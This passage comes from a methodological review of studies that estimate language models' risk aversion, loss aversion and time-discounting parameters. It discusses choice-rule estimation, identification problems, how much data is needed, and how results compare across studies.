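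Temperature may still affect Claude, even though its estimates were flat. Helzner calculated that the design could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed an effect in Claude as large as GPT-4o's.

### How many draws are enough

The factor p(1 − p), which makes menus near indifference the most informative, is the slope of the choice probability plotted against the logit gap. Where that slope is steep, a small change in β shows up in the answers. When κ is known, the number of draws from a single menu needed to estimate β with a standard error of s is

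n = 1 / [s² (κ/τ)² (ΔR)² p(1 − p)]

Suppose κ is 0.4, β is 0.004, the temperature is 1 and the target for s is 0.0004, a tenth of β. For the first menu above, where ΔR is 419 and p is 0.89, the formula gives about 2,340 draws. A second menu offers one portfolio with a 5 per cent return and 20 per cent risk, and another with a 12 per cent return and 45 per cent risk. Here ΔR is 1,744 and the model is almost exactly indifferent, so about 52 draws are enough. Being closer to indifference cuts the number of draws by a factor of only 2.6, and the larger ΔR cuts it by a further factor of 17. The most useful menus for estimating β therefore offer a large difference in risk and a difference in return that roughly offsets it.

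A menu at exact indifference is useless for estimating κ, however, because the model splits evenly whatever κ is. A design made up entirely of such menus would locate β without revealing how sharply the answers change on either side. Buchanan and Foster give the general formula for many menus with both parameters unknown. Leaving aside the intercept, the number of draws per menu is

m = τ² / (κ²s²) × (β, 1) M⁻¹ (β, 1)ᵀ

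where M adds up, over the menus, p(1 − p) times the matrix of squares and products of Δμ and ΔR. Applied to the two menus just compared, it again gives about 52 draws each. The near-indifferent menu supplies almost all the precision on β, and the other one is there to estimate κ.

Because s is squared in the formula, halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. The formula also depends on β and κ, which the researcher doesn't yet know. Buchanan and Foster propose calculating the number of draws for a range of plausible values and using the largest. A two-wave plan needs fewer draws. The first wave covers a broad range of menus to get rough estimates, and the second puts most of its draws on menus near the estimated point of indifference.

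### A standard model that fails

The choice of utility function can ruin an estimate even with unlimited data. Apesteguia and Ballester (*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, 2015) showed this for constant relative risk aversion, one of the most common measures of risk attitude. In that model, the utility of x dollars is x^(1−ω)/(1−ω), and a higher ω means greater aversion to risk. In their example, a person chooses between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. Someone with an ω below 0.19 should prefer the gamble, and someone with a higher ω should prefer the $5. Adding Gumbel noise of a fixed size to expected utility gives the following choice probabilities.

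| Risk aversion ω | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | 49% |
| 0.32 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

When ω is above 0.75, the model predicts that a more risk-averse chooser will gamble more often. As ω rises, the utilities of both options shrink towards zero, and so does the difference between them. The noise stays the same size, so the predicted probability of gambling approaches 50%.

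A chooser who gambles a third of the time could therefore have an ω of 0.32 or of 2, and no number of repetitions of this menu would show which. No value of ω fits a chooser who gambles less than 22 per cent of the time, so the estimate stays at 0.75 however cautious the chooser is. In an experiment with 253 people, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated an average ω of 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with a model that avoids this problem. Among the most risk-averse subjects, the figures were 1.46 and 1.87.

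They fix this by adding the noise to ω instead of to utility. A person's risk aversion then varies a little from one choice to the next, and the chance of gambling always falls as the average ω rises. They found a similar flaw in standard models of time preference, but it has little practical effect because it arises only with very distant payments. It doesn't arise in choices between money now and money later, because the immediate sum keeps its full value at any discount rate.

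Other economists think the criticism goes too far. In *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, Anna Conte and John Hey concluded that the model does not have the drawbacks claimed for it. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the objection to examples like the one above but not the demand that a more risk-averse chooser should always pick the safer option more often. An extremely cautious person looks only at the worst outcome, so they should be nearly indifferent between two gambles with the same worst outcome. Such a pair of gambles is a poor test of risk aversion, but that is not a flaw in the choice rule.

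They also show that the problem depends on the scale to which the noise is added. If it is added to certainty equivalents, measured in dollars, the two candidates in the example can be told apart. With noise of one dollar, a chooser with an ω of 0.32 gambles 25 per cent of the time and one with an ω of 2 only 2 per cent. This fix is reliable for choices between a gamble and a sure amount, but under constant relative risk aversion it can still fail when both options are risky.

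A second repair is to estimate the noise level along with ω, separately for each chooser. When Keffert and Schweizer imposed one noise level on a whole group of people, the standard model's estimates of ω fell within a narrow range. With individual noise levels, the estimates mostly agreed with those from better-behaved models. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, add that an estimated noise level absorbs a rescaling of utility common to all tasks, but that distortions can arise when groups of tasks have different effective scales and the researcher imposes one noise level on all of them. Imposing a single level is the constant-κ assumption again, and the risk of distortion is a reason to estimate a separate κ for each kind of task as well as for each model.

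Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by choosing a utility function that is linear in β. Each unit increase in β changes the logit gap by the same amount, κΔR, so the gap never reverses direction. But the function is less plausible as an account of the value of money. It averages x − βx² over the possible returns x, and this expression starts to fall once x exceeds 1/(2β). When β is 0.004, the threshold is a return of 125 per cent, which hardly matters. At their highest estimate, 0.0114, it is 44 per cent, which a portfolio with an expected return of 18 per cent and a standard deviation of 55 per cent could easily exceed.

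When the chooser is a person, no one can observe the noise, so where to put it is partly a matter of taste. In a language model, the sampler adds its noise to the logits, but what the logits are proportional to is an open question. With an open-weight model, a researcher could regress the logit gaps on differences in expected utility and on differences in certainty equivalents, and see which fits better.

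### Answers that never vary

Maximum likelihood needs some variation in the answers. Suppose a model chooses between a portfolio with a 5 per cent return and 10 per cent risk and one with a 12 per cent return and 20 per cent risk, and takes the riskier one in all 20 draws. When the returns are the same but the risks are 20 and 45 per cent, it takes the safer one in all 20 draws. The first result puts β below 0.0167 and the second puts it above 0.0040. Any value in between is consistent with every answer, and for any such value a larger κ makes those answers more likely. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as κ grows and has no maximum. Software will still report an estimate, usually with an enormous standard error, but the estimate depends on when the search stopped.

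Such data are common, since Mikaelson and colleagues found that most frontier models switch in a single step, and they are inevitable at temperature zero. They still restrict β to an interval, and researchers should report that interval. Adding menus between the two thresholds narrows it. Raising the temperature can also help because it makes extreme probabilities less extreme, but it also makes invalid answers more likely. Researchers who can read the logits avoid the problem altogether. They can see that a logit gap of 15 is a stronger preference than a gap of 5, even though both would usually produce 20 identical answers.

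In the study by Cook and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered the other player nothing. The researchers could not estimate its parameters, but they inferred that its aversion to inequality was quite low. Their utility function supports a weaker conclusion. A dictator that offers nothing gets a utility of 1 − a, where a measures how much it dislikes getting more than the other player, and one that splits evenly gets 0.5. Offering nothing is therefore the best choice whenever a is below one half, so constant offers of zero can't distinguish a model that moderately dislikes inequality from one that doesn't mind it at all.

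### Priors and fitted curves

Bayesian estimation always gives an answer in such cases. The researcher starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood. The result is the posterior, which gives a credible interval for the parameter. Helzner points out that when every choice is the best available one, the likelihood keeps increasing as sensitivity increases, and only the prior keeps the estimate of sensitivity finite. The upper end of the interval then depends mostly on the prior.

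Researchers therefore need to justify their prior. For the insurance task, Helzner chose one with a median sensitivity of about 20 because simulated agents drawn from it picked the best option about 78 per cent of the time, a rate that seemed plausible in advance. Comparing the spread of sensitivity before and after the data shows how much the prior mattered. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation fell from 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.29, so the estimates depended mostly on the observed choices.

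Estimates of other parameters in the same model remained imprecise. The language models had to judge how likely each outcome was, so the model includes beliefs as well as utilities, and choices depend only on the two combined. Believing an outcome is likely can therefore produce the same choices as assigning it a high utility. Adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them. But in simulations with a realistic number of choices, replacing half the problems with such gambles narrowed the intervals for utilities by less than 1 per cent. Identifiability is therefore necessary for a useful estimate but does not guarantee one. Buchanan and Foster's menus avoid confusing beliefs with utilities by stating the return and risk of every portfolio.

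Fitting a curve to indifference points, as Ross and colleagues did for time discounting, does not require the choice rule. In the earlier example, $1,000 is worth $800 now if it arrives in 12 months and $700 if it arrives in 24. The best-fitting discount rate k for these two points is about 0.0188 per month, and the curve misses them by about $16 at 12 months and $11 at 24.

This method works even if the model never varies its answers, because an abrupt switch still locates the indifference point to within the spacing of the menu. It also avoids the Apesteguia–Ballester problem, since the errors are in dollars and don't shrink as the parameter grows. But it discards the strength of each preference. If the model's answers at 12 months drift from 60 per cent to 40 per cent over a range of $200, while at 24 months they flip within $10, the 12-month figure of $800 is much rougher than the 24-month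 figure of $700. An unweighted curve fit treats the two as equally reliable, whereas the likelihood gives more weight to the 24-month figure. The fitted curve also contains no κ, so it predicts which option the model will favour on a new menu but not how often the model will choose it.

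## Risk aversion and loss aversion

A chooser's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the smallest sure amount they would accept in its place. The chooser is risk averse over the gamble if that amount is below the gamble's expected value, and the difference is the risk premium. Someone who would swap an even chance of $100 or nothing for $45, but no less, has a risk premium of $5. This definition applies under any utility function, but a risk-aversion parameter has meaning only within a particular one. Many studies of language models take that function from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992.

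### The value and weighting functions

Prospect theory assigns values to gains and losses from a reference point, usually zero, instead of to total wealth. The 1992 value function is

v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss

The exponent α sets the curvature. When it is below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, so the chooser is cautious with gains but tends to gamble to avoid a sure loss. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 2.25 for people, which means that losing $100 counts 2.25 times as much as winning $100. Some researchers use a separate exponent for losses.

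A second function turns each probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ)

When φ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. When φ is 0.685, an estimate for people in Vietnam, a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.17 and a 90 per cent chance a weight of 0.77, so unlikely outcomes count for too much and very likely ones for too little. For a gamble with a single prize, or with one gain and one loss, the utility is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight.

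A risk premium can come from either the value function or the probability weighting function. An even chance of $100 is worth $45.50 to a chooser with an α of 0.88 and weights equal to the probabilities. It is worth $45.20 to a chooser with a linear value function and a φ of 0.685. Changing the odds distinguishes the two choosers, because a 10 per cent chance of $100 is worth $7.30 to the first and $17.10 to the second.

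### Curvature in place of loss aversion

Suppose a model is indifferent between nothing and an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The gamble's expected value is $25, so the model is giving up $25 to avoid it. If the weighting function is the same for gains and losses, the weights cancel and each of these parameter sets fits exactly:

| Value function | Exponent for gains | Exponent for losses | λ |
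|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Strongly curved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| More curved for gains | 0.88 | 0.957 | 1.00 |

Someone who is risk averse but not loss averse could give the same answer. For example, a person with no reference point who owns $300 and whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth is also indifferent, since 450 × 200 = 300².

Choices from more menus can separate these explanations. An even chance of $150 or nothing is worth $75 to the first chooser in the table and $37.50 to the second. Cutting the stakes to a $15 gain and a $10 loss leaves those two choosers indifferent, but the person with $300 now accepts. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, explain which menus carry information about λ. When every outcome is a gain, λ has no effect. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the values of both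 options, so the researcher can't separate it from the scale parameter. Only mixed gambles measure loss aversion, but the researcher still needs the other kinds to estimate the curvature.

### Estimates of risk aversion

Ross and colleagues fitted five parameters to the certainty equivalents that GPT 4 and GPT 4 Turbo gave for gain, loss and mixed gambles. The parameters were separate exponents and probability-weighting parameters for gains and losses, and a loss-aversion coefficient, λ. Both models were less risk averse over gains than people and did not distort the probabilities of gains. Over losses, GPT 4 was risk averse, while GPT 4 Turbo took risks, as people do, and distorted probabilities more than people do.

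The prompts stated the expected value, which may explain the undistorted probabilities for gains. They also stated it for losses, so it can't explain GPT 4 Turbo's behaviour there. Ross and colleagues found that GPT 4 Turbo was less reliable with losses and sometimes made riskier choices than its own stated strategy implied. Some of the apparent probability distortion in its fitted weighting curve may therefore come from inconsistent choices.

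Buchanan and Foster estimated a different quantity, the coefficient β in the utility μ − βR, for twelve models choosing between portfolios. Every estimate was positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. The five proprietary models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, fell between about 0.004 and 0.007.

A portfolio with an expected return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent illustrates the nearly fourfold range in β. If the standard deviation rises to 35 per cent, the expected return must rise to 11.1 per cent to compensate for the added risk at the lowest β, and to 15.2 per cent at the highest. An adviser built on the model with the lowest β would therefore recommend some portfolios that an adviser built on the model with the highest β would reject.

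These estimates show that the models avoid volatile portfolios, but not why. A portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent often loses money. The quadratic function has no loss-aversion parameter (λ), so a model that gave extra weight to losses would get a higher β.

The newest systems look closer to risk neutral, at least on simple gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues divide the risk premium by the spread of the gamble to compare experiments with different payoffs. On the 20-token gamble, GPT-5.6 Sol's premium is 2.5 per cent of the distance between the two payoffs, the same as a risk-neutral model gets from that menu. This does not contradict the positive β in all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models. Those were mostly older models, they answered in a single token, and they faced possible losses. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these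 differences matters.

### The same lotteries in numbers and in words

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, took 35 pairs of lotteries from the Vietnamese study and presented each pair 256 times to each of seven models, for 8,960 choices per model. In the first 14 pairs, the safer lottery pays $40 with a probability of 30 per cent and $10 otherwise. The riskier one pays $5 with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise a prize that rises from $68 to $1,700 across the pairs. A chooser who maximizes expected value switches to the riskier lottery at the seventh pair, when the prize reaches $150. Another 14 pairs also involve only gains. The remaining seven mix gains and losses, and are used to measure loss aversion.

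The estimates of the exponent α ran from 0.43 to 0.60, compared with 0.67 for the Vietnamese subjects. A lower α means stronger risk aversion under the formula Wang, Lin and colleagues use, although they describe these estimates as showing slightly weaker risk aversion than people's. A 50% chance of winning $100 is worth the same as a guaranteed $36 when α is 0.67, and a guaranteed $25 when α is 0.5.

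Even that reading is doubtful, because the choice rule has no scale parameter. It turns the difference in utility directly into a choice probability, so α has to account for both the randomness of the answers and the attitude to risk. In the first pair, the safer lottery has an expected value of $19 and the riskier one $11.30. With undistorted probabilities, the rule predicts the safer choice 99.95 per cent of the time when α is 1 and 78 per cent of the time when α is 0.5. A risk-neutral model that answers somewhat erratically can therefore receive a low α estimate and look risk averse.

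The estimates of λ were even harder to interpret. The fitting procedure stopped at its lower limit of 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and at its upper limit of 4.000 for GPT-5 Mini. The likelihood was still improving at those limits, so these values are not measurements of λ. The estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.50.

The researchers then replaced the numerical probabilities with words. To find out what a word meant to a model, they had it choose between a stated chance of $100 and, for instance, a "likely" $100, and looked for the stated chance at which it chose each option half the time. People put "likely" at about 80 per cent. The equivalent was 65 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B, 42 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5 for Qwen2.5 7B. A model that understands "likely" but avoids vague offers would also produce a low figure. Finally, the researchers rewrote the lotteries with the closest pairs of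 words, scaled each pair's probabilities to add up to one, and fitted the parameters again. The table compares the original lotteries with the version that used words in both options.

| Model | α, numbers | α, words | λ, numbers | λ, words | φ, numbers | φ, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 1.478 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.267 | 0.577 | 1.332 |
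| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.429 | 0.344 | 0.010 | 4.000 | 3.645 | 0.987 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.503 | 0.589 | 1.909 | 2.531 | 0.896 | 1.742 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.598 | 0.607 | 1.213 | 1.815 | 0.867 | 0.664 |

The exponent α changed least. Loss aversion rose by half in Qwen2.5 32B. The weighting parameter φ crossed 1 in four of the five models, which reverses the direction of the distortion. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that equivalent expressions of uncertainty lead to different choices.

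The words they substituted did not always match the original probabilities, though. For Qwen2.5 32B, they replaced 10 per cent with "somewhat likely", which that model had treated as 46 per cent, and 90 per cent with "almost certain". After scaling, the probabilities are 32 and 68 per cent, so the lottery had changed. The match was much closer for Qwen2.5 14B, where the words for 10 and 90 per cent scale to 11 and 89 per cent. That model's λ and φ still changed by far more than their confidence intervals. This is the study's best evidence that wording has an effect, although the model's original fit had failed the researchers' reliability test.

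The estimator also seems to move λ. An intermediate version used words only in the lotteries over gains and left the mixed lotteries unchanged, yet Mistral 7B's λ fell from 0.570 to 0.010 and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 0.010 to 4.000. Only the mixed lotteries measure loss aversion, so rewording the others should not have changed λ. One likely reason is that the fit estimates all three parameters together, so λ shifts to compensate when the others do. The prompts also included the model's earlier answers, so the new wording could have influenced its choices in the mixed lotteries.

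### Loss aversion in choices and in ratings

Studies that include more mixed gambles find little loss aversion. In June 2026, Marks and Vollberg gave nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, 90 choices per run with stakes of up to £12. A third of the choices were mixed gambles. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Five models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10 per cent of the time when it had the lower.

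The models also rated how good or bad each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When they rated one outcome per prompt, eight of the nine models gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, and the bias towards gains disappeared or reversed. Inferring loss aversion from the single ratings would give the opposite sign from inferring it from people's choices between gambles.

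Marks and Vollberg do not interpret λ when the fitted model predicts at least 98 per cent of choices correctly, because such regular choices barely constrain it. In a second experiment, about buying stocks, the fitted model's accuracy was below 98 per cent for only one combination of language model and prompt, where λ was 1.007.

Estimates of λ slightly above or below 1 can come from the menu of gambles alone. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, offered ChatGPT-4o even chances of winning $6 or losing an amount that rose in steps of $1. They estimated λ as the average of two ratios, the gain divided by the largest accepted loss and the gain divided by the smallest rejected loss. A chooser who weighs gains and losses equally accepts a loss of $5, rejects $7 and has no preference at $6. Its λ is 1.10 if it rejects the $6 loss and 0.93 if it accepts. ChatGPT-4o's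 default λ was 1.09, which they describe as a very minor loss-aversion bias, but an unbiased model that rejects ties would score almost the same.

Whether any of these figures is low by human standards depends on the benchmark. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite three meta-analyses of human loss aversion, with averages of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The 1.07 comes from a reanalysis, which Yechiam co-wrote, of the data behind the 1.96. It used only lotteries that had equal-sized gains and losses and were not ordered. Nearly every language model seems unusually indifferent to losses when compared with a benchmark of 2.25, but most are ordinary when compared with 1.07.

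### Moving the parameters with text and training

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, use written profiles to set λ. They offered four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even chances of losing $100 or winning various sums. They report baseline values from 1.12 to 1.90 and compare them with the human value of 2.25. However, the 1.12 comes from a profile of an analytical investor who decides by expected value, so it is not a default. A model that followed this profile exactly would have a λ of 1. A profile of an investor who finds losses particularly painful raised λ to 3.00.

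Yee and Koh put loss aversion in their top tier of validation, which requires a calibrated value within 20 per cent of the human benchmark. But their calibrated value of 3.00 is 33 per cent above the benchmark of 2.25. Their results do show that the human value lies between the values for the two profiles, but a researcher who wanted 2.25 would have to find a description that produces it.

They also argue that the profiles change a real underlying parameter and don't just evoke a stereotype. Their evidence is that λ, pooled across all profiles, correlates at 0.42 with a separate measure, the tendency to hold on to losing investments. But a profile that says losses are painful would raise both measures, so the correlation would appear even if the model were only acting out the description. A correlation among runs with the same profile would be better evidence.

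Economic terms seem to work less well in prompts than a description of an investor, since telling GPT-4 to be risk averse had no reliable effect. A single example of a cautious choice worked better. But when Ross and colleagues gave GPT-4 one example about a gain and another about a loss, it mixed them up, and the effect weakened or disappeared.

Text not meant as an instruction can have the same effect. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed ChatGPT-4o the abstract of the meta-analysis that found a human λ of 1.96, and the model's λ rose from 1.09 to 1.79. When they showed it the abstract that reported 1.07, its λ was 1.04. In another experiment, they described an invented study whose participants were loss averse. The model's λ was 1.26 when the study had 10,583 participants and 1.22 when it had 43, so sample size made little difference.

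They interpret this as mimicry of human bias. But in the experiment with the abstracts, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so a model that adopted the reported behaviour may just have been following it. Either way, a λ measured with a research paper in the prompt mostly reflects the behaviour reported in that paper.

Training can set a parameter more precisely than a profile can. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until its logit gaps matched those implied by a chosen β. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, their estimator returned 0.000087 and 0.004560 on menus that the model had not seen in training. They state that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the standard errors are 0.000003 and 0.000017, so both estimates are more than three standard errors from their targets. These differences are too small to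 matter in practice. The exercise shows that the procedure can measure a preference of the assumed form when a model has one, but not that models without this fine-tuning have one.

### Comparisons across studies

The various risk-aversion parameters are not interchangeable, and one of them runs in the opposite direction.

| Measure | Used by | Risk-neutral value | More risk averse means |
|---|---|---|---|
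| Exponent α, for gains | Ross and colleagues; Wang, Lin and colleagues | 1 | Lower |
| Relative risk aversion ω | Apesteguia and Ballester | 0 | Higher |
| Quadratic coefficient β | Buchanan and Foster | 0 | Higher |
| Risk premium divided by spread | Mikaelson and colleagues | 0 | Higher |

The size of β also depends on the units. Buchanan and Foster measure returns in percentage points, and writing 5 per cent as 0.05 would multiply every β by 100. For someone whose whole wealth is in the portfolio, β can be roughly converted to ω. Close to a return of zero, ω is 200β, which ranges from 0.6 to 2.3 across the twelve models. The conversion differs at other returns because the quadratic function does not keep relative risk aversion constant.

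When gains and losses have different exponents, the loss-aversion coefficient λ depends on the units of the payoffs. For the third chooser in the table of mixed-gamble explanations, the same choices and exponents give a λ of 1.00 with payoffs in dollars and 0.70 with payoffs in cents. Ross and colleagues used separate exponents, as did Marks and Vollberg for their range of 0.88 to 1.59, so these estimates can't be compared directly with those from a study in another currency. The units cancel when gains and losses share a single exponent, as in Marks and Vollberg's additional estimates for GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, which were between 1.005 and 1.28.

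Differences in stakes also complicate comparisons with people. Yee and Koh point out that human loss aversion is typically stronger with real money than with hypothetical sums, so a gap between a model and a human benchmark may arise partly because the model has no real money at stake.

Comparing models within one study avoids most of these problems. Qwen 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B saw the same portfolios in the same words, and Buchanan and Foster fitted the same function to both. The nearly fourfold difference in β therefore reflects how the two models responded to those portfolios, even if neither estimate would apply to another task.

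## Time discounting

A discount rate depends on both the formula and the unit of time. Some researchers report language models' discount rates per day and others per year, and they use different groups of people for comparison, so their conclusions can look more contradictory than they are.

### Three models of discounting

Under exponential discounting, an amount A that arrives after t months is worth

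V = A e^(−rt)

and loses value at the same rate r throughout. Under hyperbolic discounting, V = A / (1 + kt), as in the earlier examples. The rate of loss is then k / (1 + kt), which falls as the delay grows. Under present-biased discounting, a payment keeps its full value only if it arrives now. Any later payment is worth

V = b δ^t A

where δ is a monthly discount factor slightly below 1, and b, also below 1, is a one-off penalty for having to wait at all.

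Suppose a chooser can have $100 now or $110 a month later, and the experimenter then delays both payments by the same amount. The table gives the present value of each payment.

| The $100 arrives | Exponential, r = 0.12 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.12 | Present-biased, b = 0.9, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 and $97.6 | $100 and $98.2 | $100 and $98.0 |
| In 1 month | $88.7 and $86.5 | $89.3 and $88.7 | $89.1 and $97.0 |
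| In 2 months | $78.7 and $76.7 | $80.6 and $80.9 | $88.2 and $96.1 |

All three choosers take the $100 when it is available now. The exponential chooser still takes it however far both payments are pushed back, because an equal delay shrinks their values by the same proportion. The hyperbolic chooser switches to the $110 once the $100 is more than about 1.7 months away. The present-biased chooser switches as soon as neither payment is immediate. Someone who switches plans to wait for the $110 but then takes the $100 when it becomes available. *The delay-reward heuristic* says the reason to discount exponentially is to avoid such reversals, and adds that people typically discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones.

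The main experiments that estimate discount rates for language models always offer one payment immediately, so they can't show a preference reversal. Researchers instead have to infer the type of discounting from how the indifference point changes with the delay.

### Finding the indifference points

Researchers who study people often find the indifference point by adjusting the offer. In *Delay discounting predicts COVID-19 vaccine booster willingness*, participants first chose between $1,000 now and $2,000 later. If they chose to wait, the immediate sum rose by $500, and each later adjustment was half the one before. Six answers locate the indifference point to within about $31. Participants repeated the procedure at seven delays, from one week to ten years. Fitting a curve to the seven points gives the discount rate.

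A fixed list is simpler but measures very low and very high discount rates poorly. *Carpe diem or carpe mañana?* compared 19 immediate sums, from 50 to 950 yuan, with 1,000 yuan in six months. Someone who always waits is assigned an indifference point of 975, halfway between the last item and 1,000. Anyone with an annual discount rate below about 10 per cent will always wait, so this list can't distinguish a rate of 4 per cent from 9 per cent.

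Psychologists also use the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kris Kirby and colleagues developed. It has 27 fixed questions and does not involve fitting a curve. Each question has a k at which a hyperbolic chooser would be indifferent:

k = (later sum / immediate sum − 1) / delay in days

A person with a hyperbolic discount rate k of 0.25 per day would be indifferent between $20 today and $55 in seven days. Anyone who takes the $20 should have a higher k. A person's score is the k that agrees with the largest number of their 27 answers.

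### Impatient and patient results

Ross and colleagues concluded that the three models that passed their screening test discounted the future more steeply than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave Kirby's questionnaire to four models and found that all four discounted less steeply than Kirby's human controls. The discount rate, k, was 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.013 for the controls.

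In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) had 16 models choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times and estimated the annual interest rate that best fit each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These estimates are easier to compare when expressed as the value today of $1,000 received in a year. The last two rows come from a second test of the Qwen models, described below.

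| Choosers and method | Estimate | Value of $1,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models, implied interest rate | 3.8 to 11.4% per year | $963 to $892 |
| Four models, Kirby questionnaire | k of 0.0016 to 0.0025 per day | $631 to $523 |
| Human controls, Kirby questionnaire | k of 0.013 per day | $174 |
| Two Qwen models, switching points, median | k of 0.018 to 0.057 per day | $132 to $46 |
| Two Qwen models, switching points, mean | k of 0.076 to 0.084 per day | $35 to $32 |

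Some models look patient on the questionnaire, mainly because the human controls they are compared with would take $174 today over $1,000 in a year. By the standard of EconEvals, these models would be very impatient.

Ross and colleagues show their fitted k values only in a chart, but the models that passed their screening test were probably more patient than Kirby's controls. The controls' k of 0.013 per day makes $1,000 in 50 years worth about $4 today, and the test probably removed any model that impatient, although Kirby's questionnaire covers much shorter delays. Ross and colleagues compared the models with a different group, the subjects of a 1991 experiment by Howard Rachlin and colleagues. Language models could be less patient than Rachlin's subjects and more patient than Kirby's, in which case the two conclusions don't conflict.

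### What else could explain the difference

Differences in the size of the sums may explain some of the gap between the human benchmarks. Kirby's questions involve tens of dollars, while the choices given to Rachlin's subjects and Ross's models involved about $1,000. People tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, so a model that ignored the size of the sum would look more patient when compared with people answering Kirby's questions than with Rachlin's subjects.

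Newer models are not reliably more patient. In EconEvals, the implied rate fell from 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus, and from 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 4.9 per cent for GPT-5. But for Google's models it fell from 7.4 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 5.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rose to 11.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Work on time discounting in language models goes back to 2023, when Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh studied whether the language of the prompt, such as German or Mandarin, changed a model's choices. Ross and colleagues later tested models from 2023 and early 2024. None of the three studies ran the same version of a model through another study's task.

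The range of delays matters because k is constant across delays only if the chooser discounts hyperbolically. If a model applies compound interest at a steady 5 per cent a year, the k implied by its choices rises from 0.004 per month at a delay of one month to 0.019 per month at 50 years. Ross and colleagues used delays of up to 50 years, so a model that compounds interest could look impatient at those delays compared with people who don't. If a model instead requires 10 per cent extra for any wait, k falls from 0.014 per day at a delay of one week to 0.0006 per day at 160 days.

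Question format has the clearest effect, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied it within the same models. In their second test, they kept the immediate sum and the delay from each Kirby question and searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model switched. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score. The two methods would give roughly the same result for a chooser with one stable k.

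The study found a switching point for Qwen3-8B on only 8 questions. It treats a missing switching point as extreme impatience, but many of them probably reflect extreme patience. The model's questionnaire score of 0.0016 means it had chosen to wait on most of the original questions, so on some of them it may have waited however small the later sum was. Leaving those questions out makes the model look more impatient than it is.

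Asking for written reasoning changed the results again, with Qwen3-4B switching choices on only 10 questions. On one question, it chose $31 today over $620 in seven days, and its reasoning mentioned inflation when it refused a smaller later sum. Even the "default" results depend on a persona, since the prompt described the chooser as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances.

The models may also have recognised the questionnaire, which is widely published. Three models from three companies had the same k and the same share of consistent answers (93 per cent), but the scoring allows only a limited set of values, so ties are likely even without recognition. A second persona, a heroin user, gave more suggestive results. Kirby found that people who used heroin had a k about twice that of the controls, and on the questionnaire the persona raised k by a factor of 1.6 in both Qwen models.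 When the search changed the sums, the same persona lowered the mean k of Qwen3-8B from 0.084 to 0.039. The model may have learned the published finding along with the questions, which would explain the difference, but each mean is based on only 8 or 9 switching points. New questions with the same implied k values but different sums would be a better test.

### The shape of the curve

Fish and colleagues also report a separate interest rate for each delay. For nine of the 16 models, the rate was highest at one month. GPT-4o's rates were 12.7 per cent at one month, 6.4 at six months, 5.7 at one year and 6.0 at five years.

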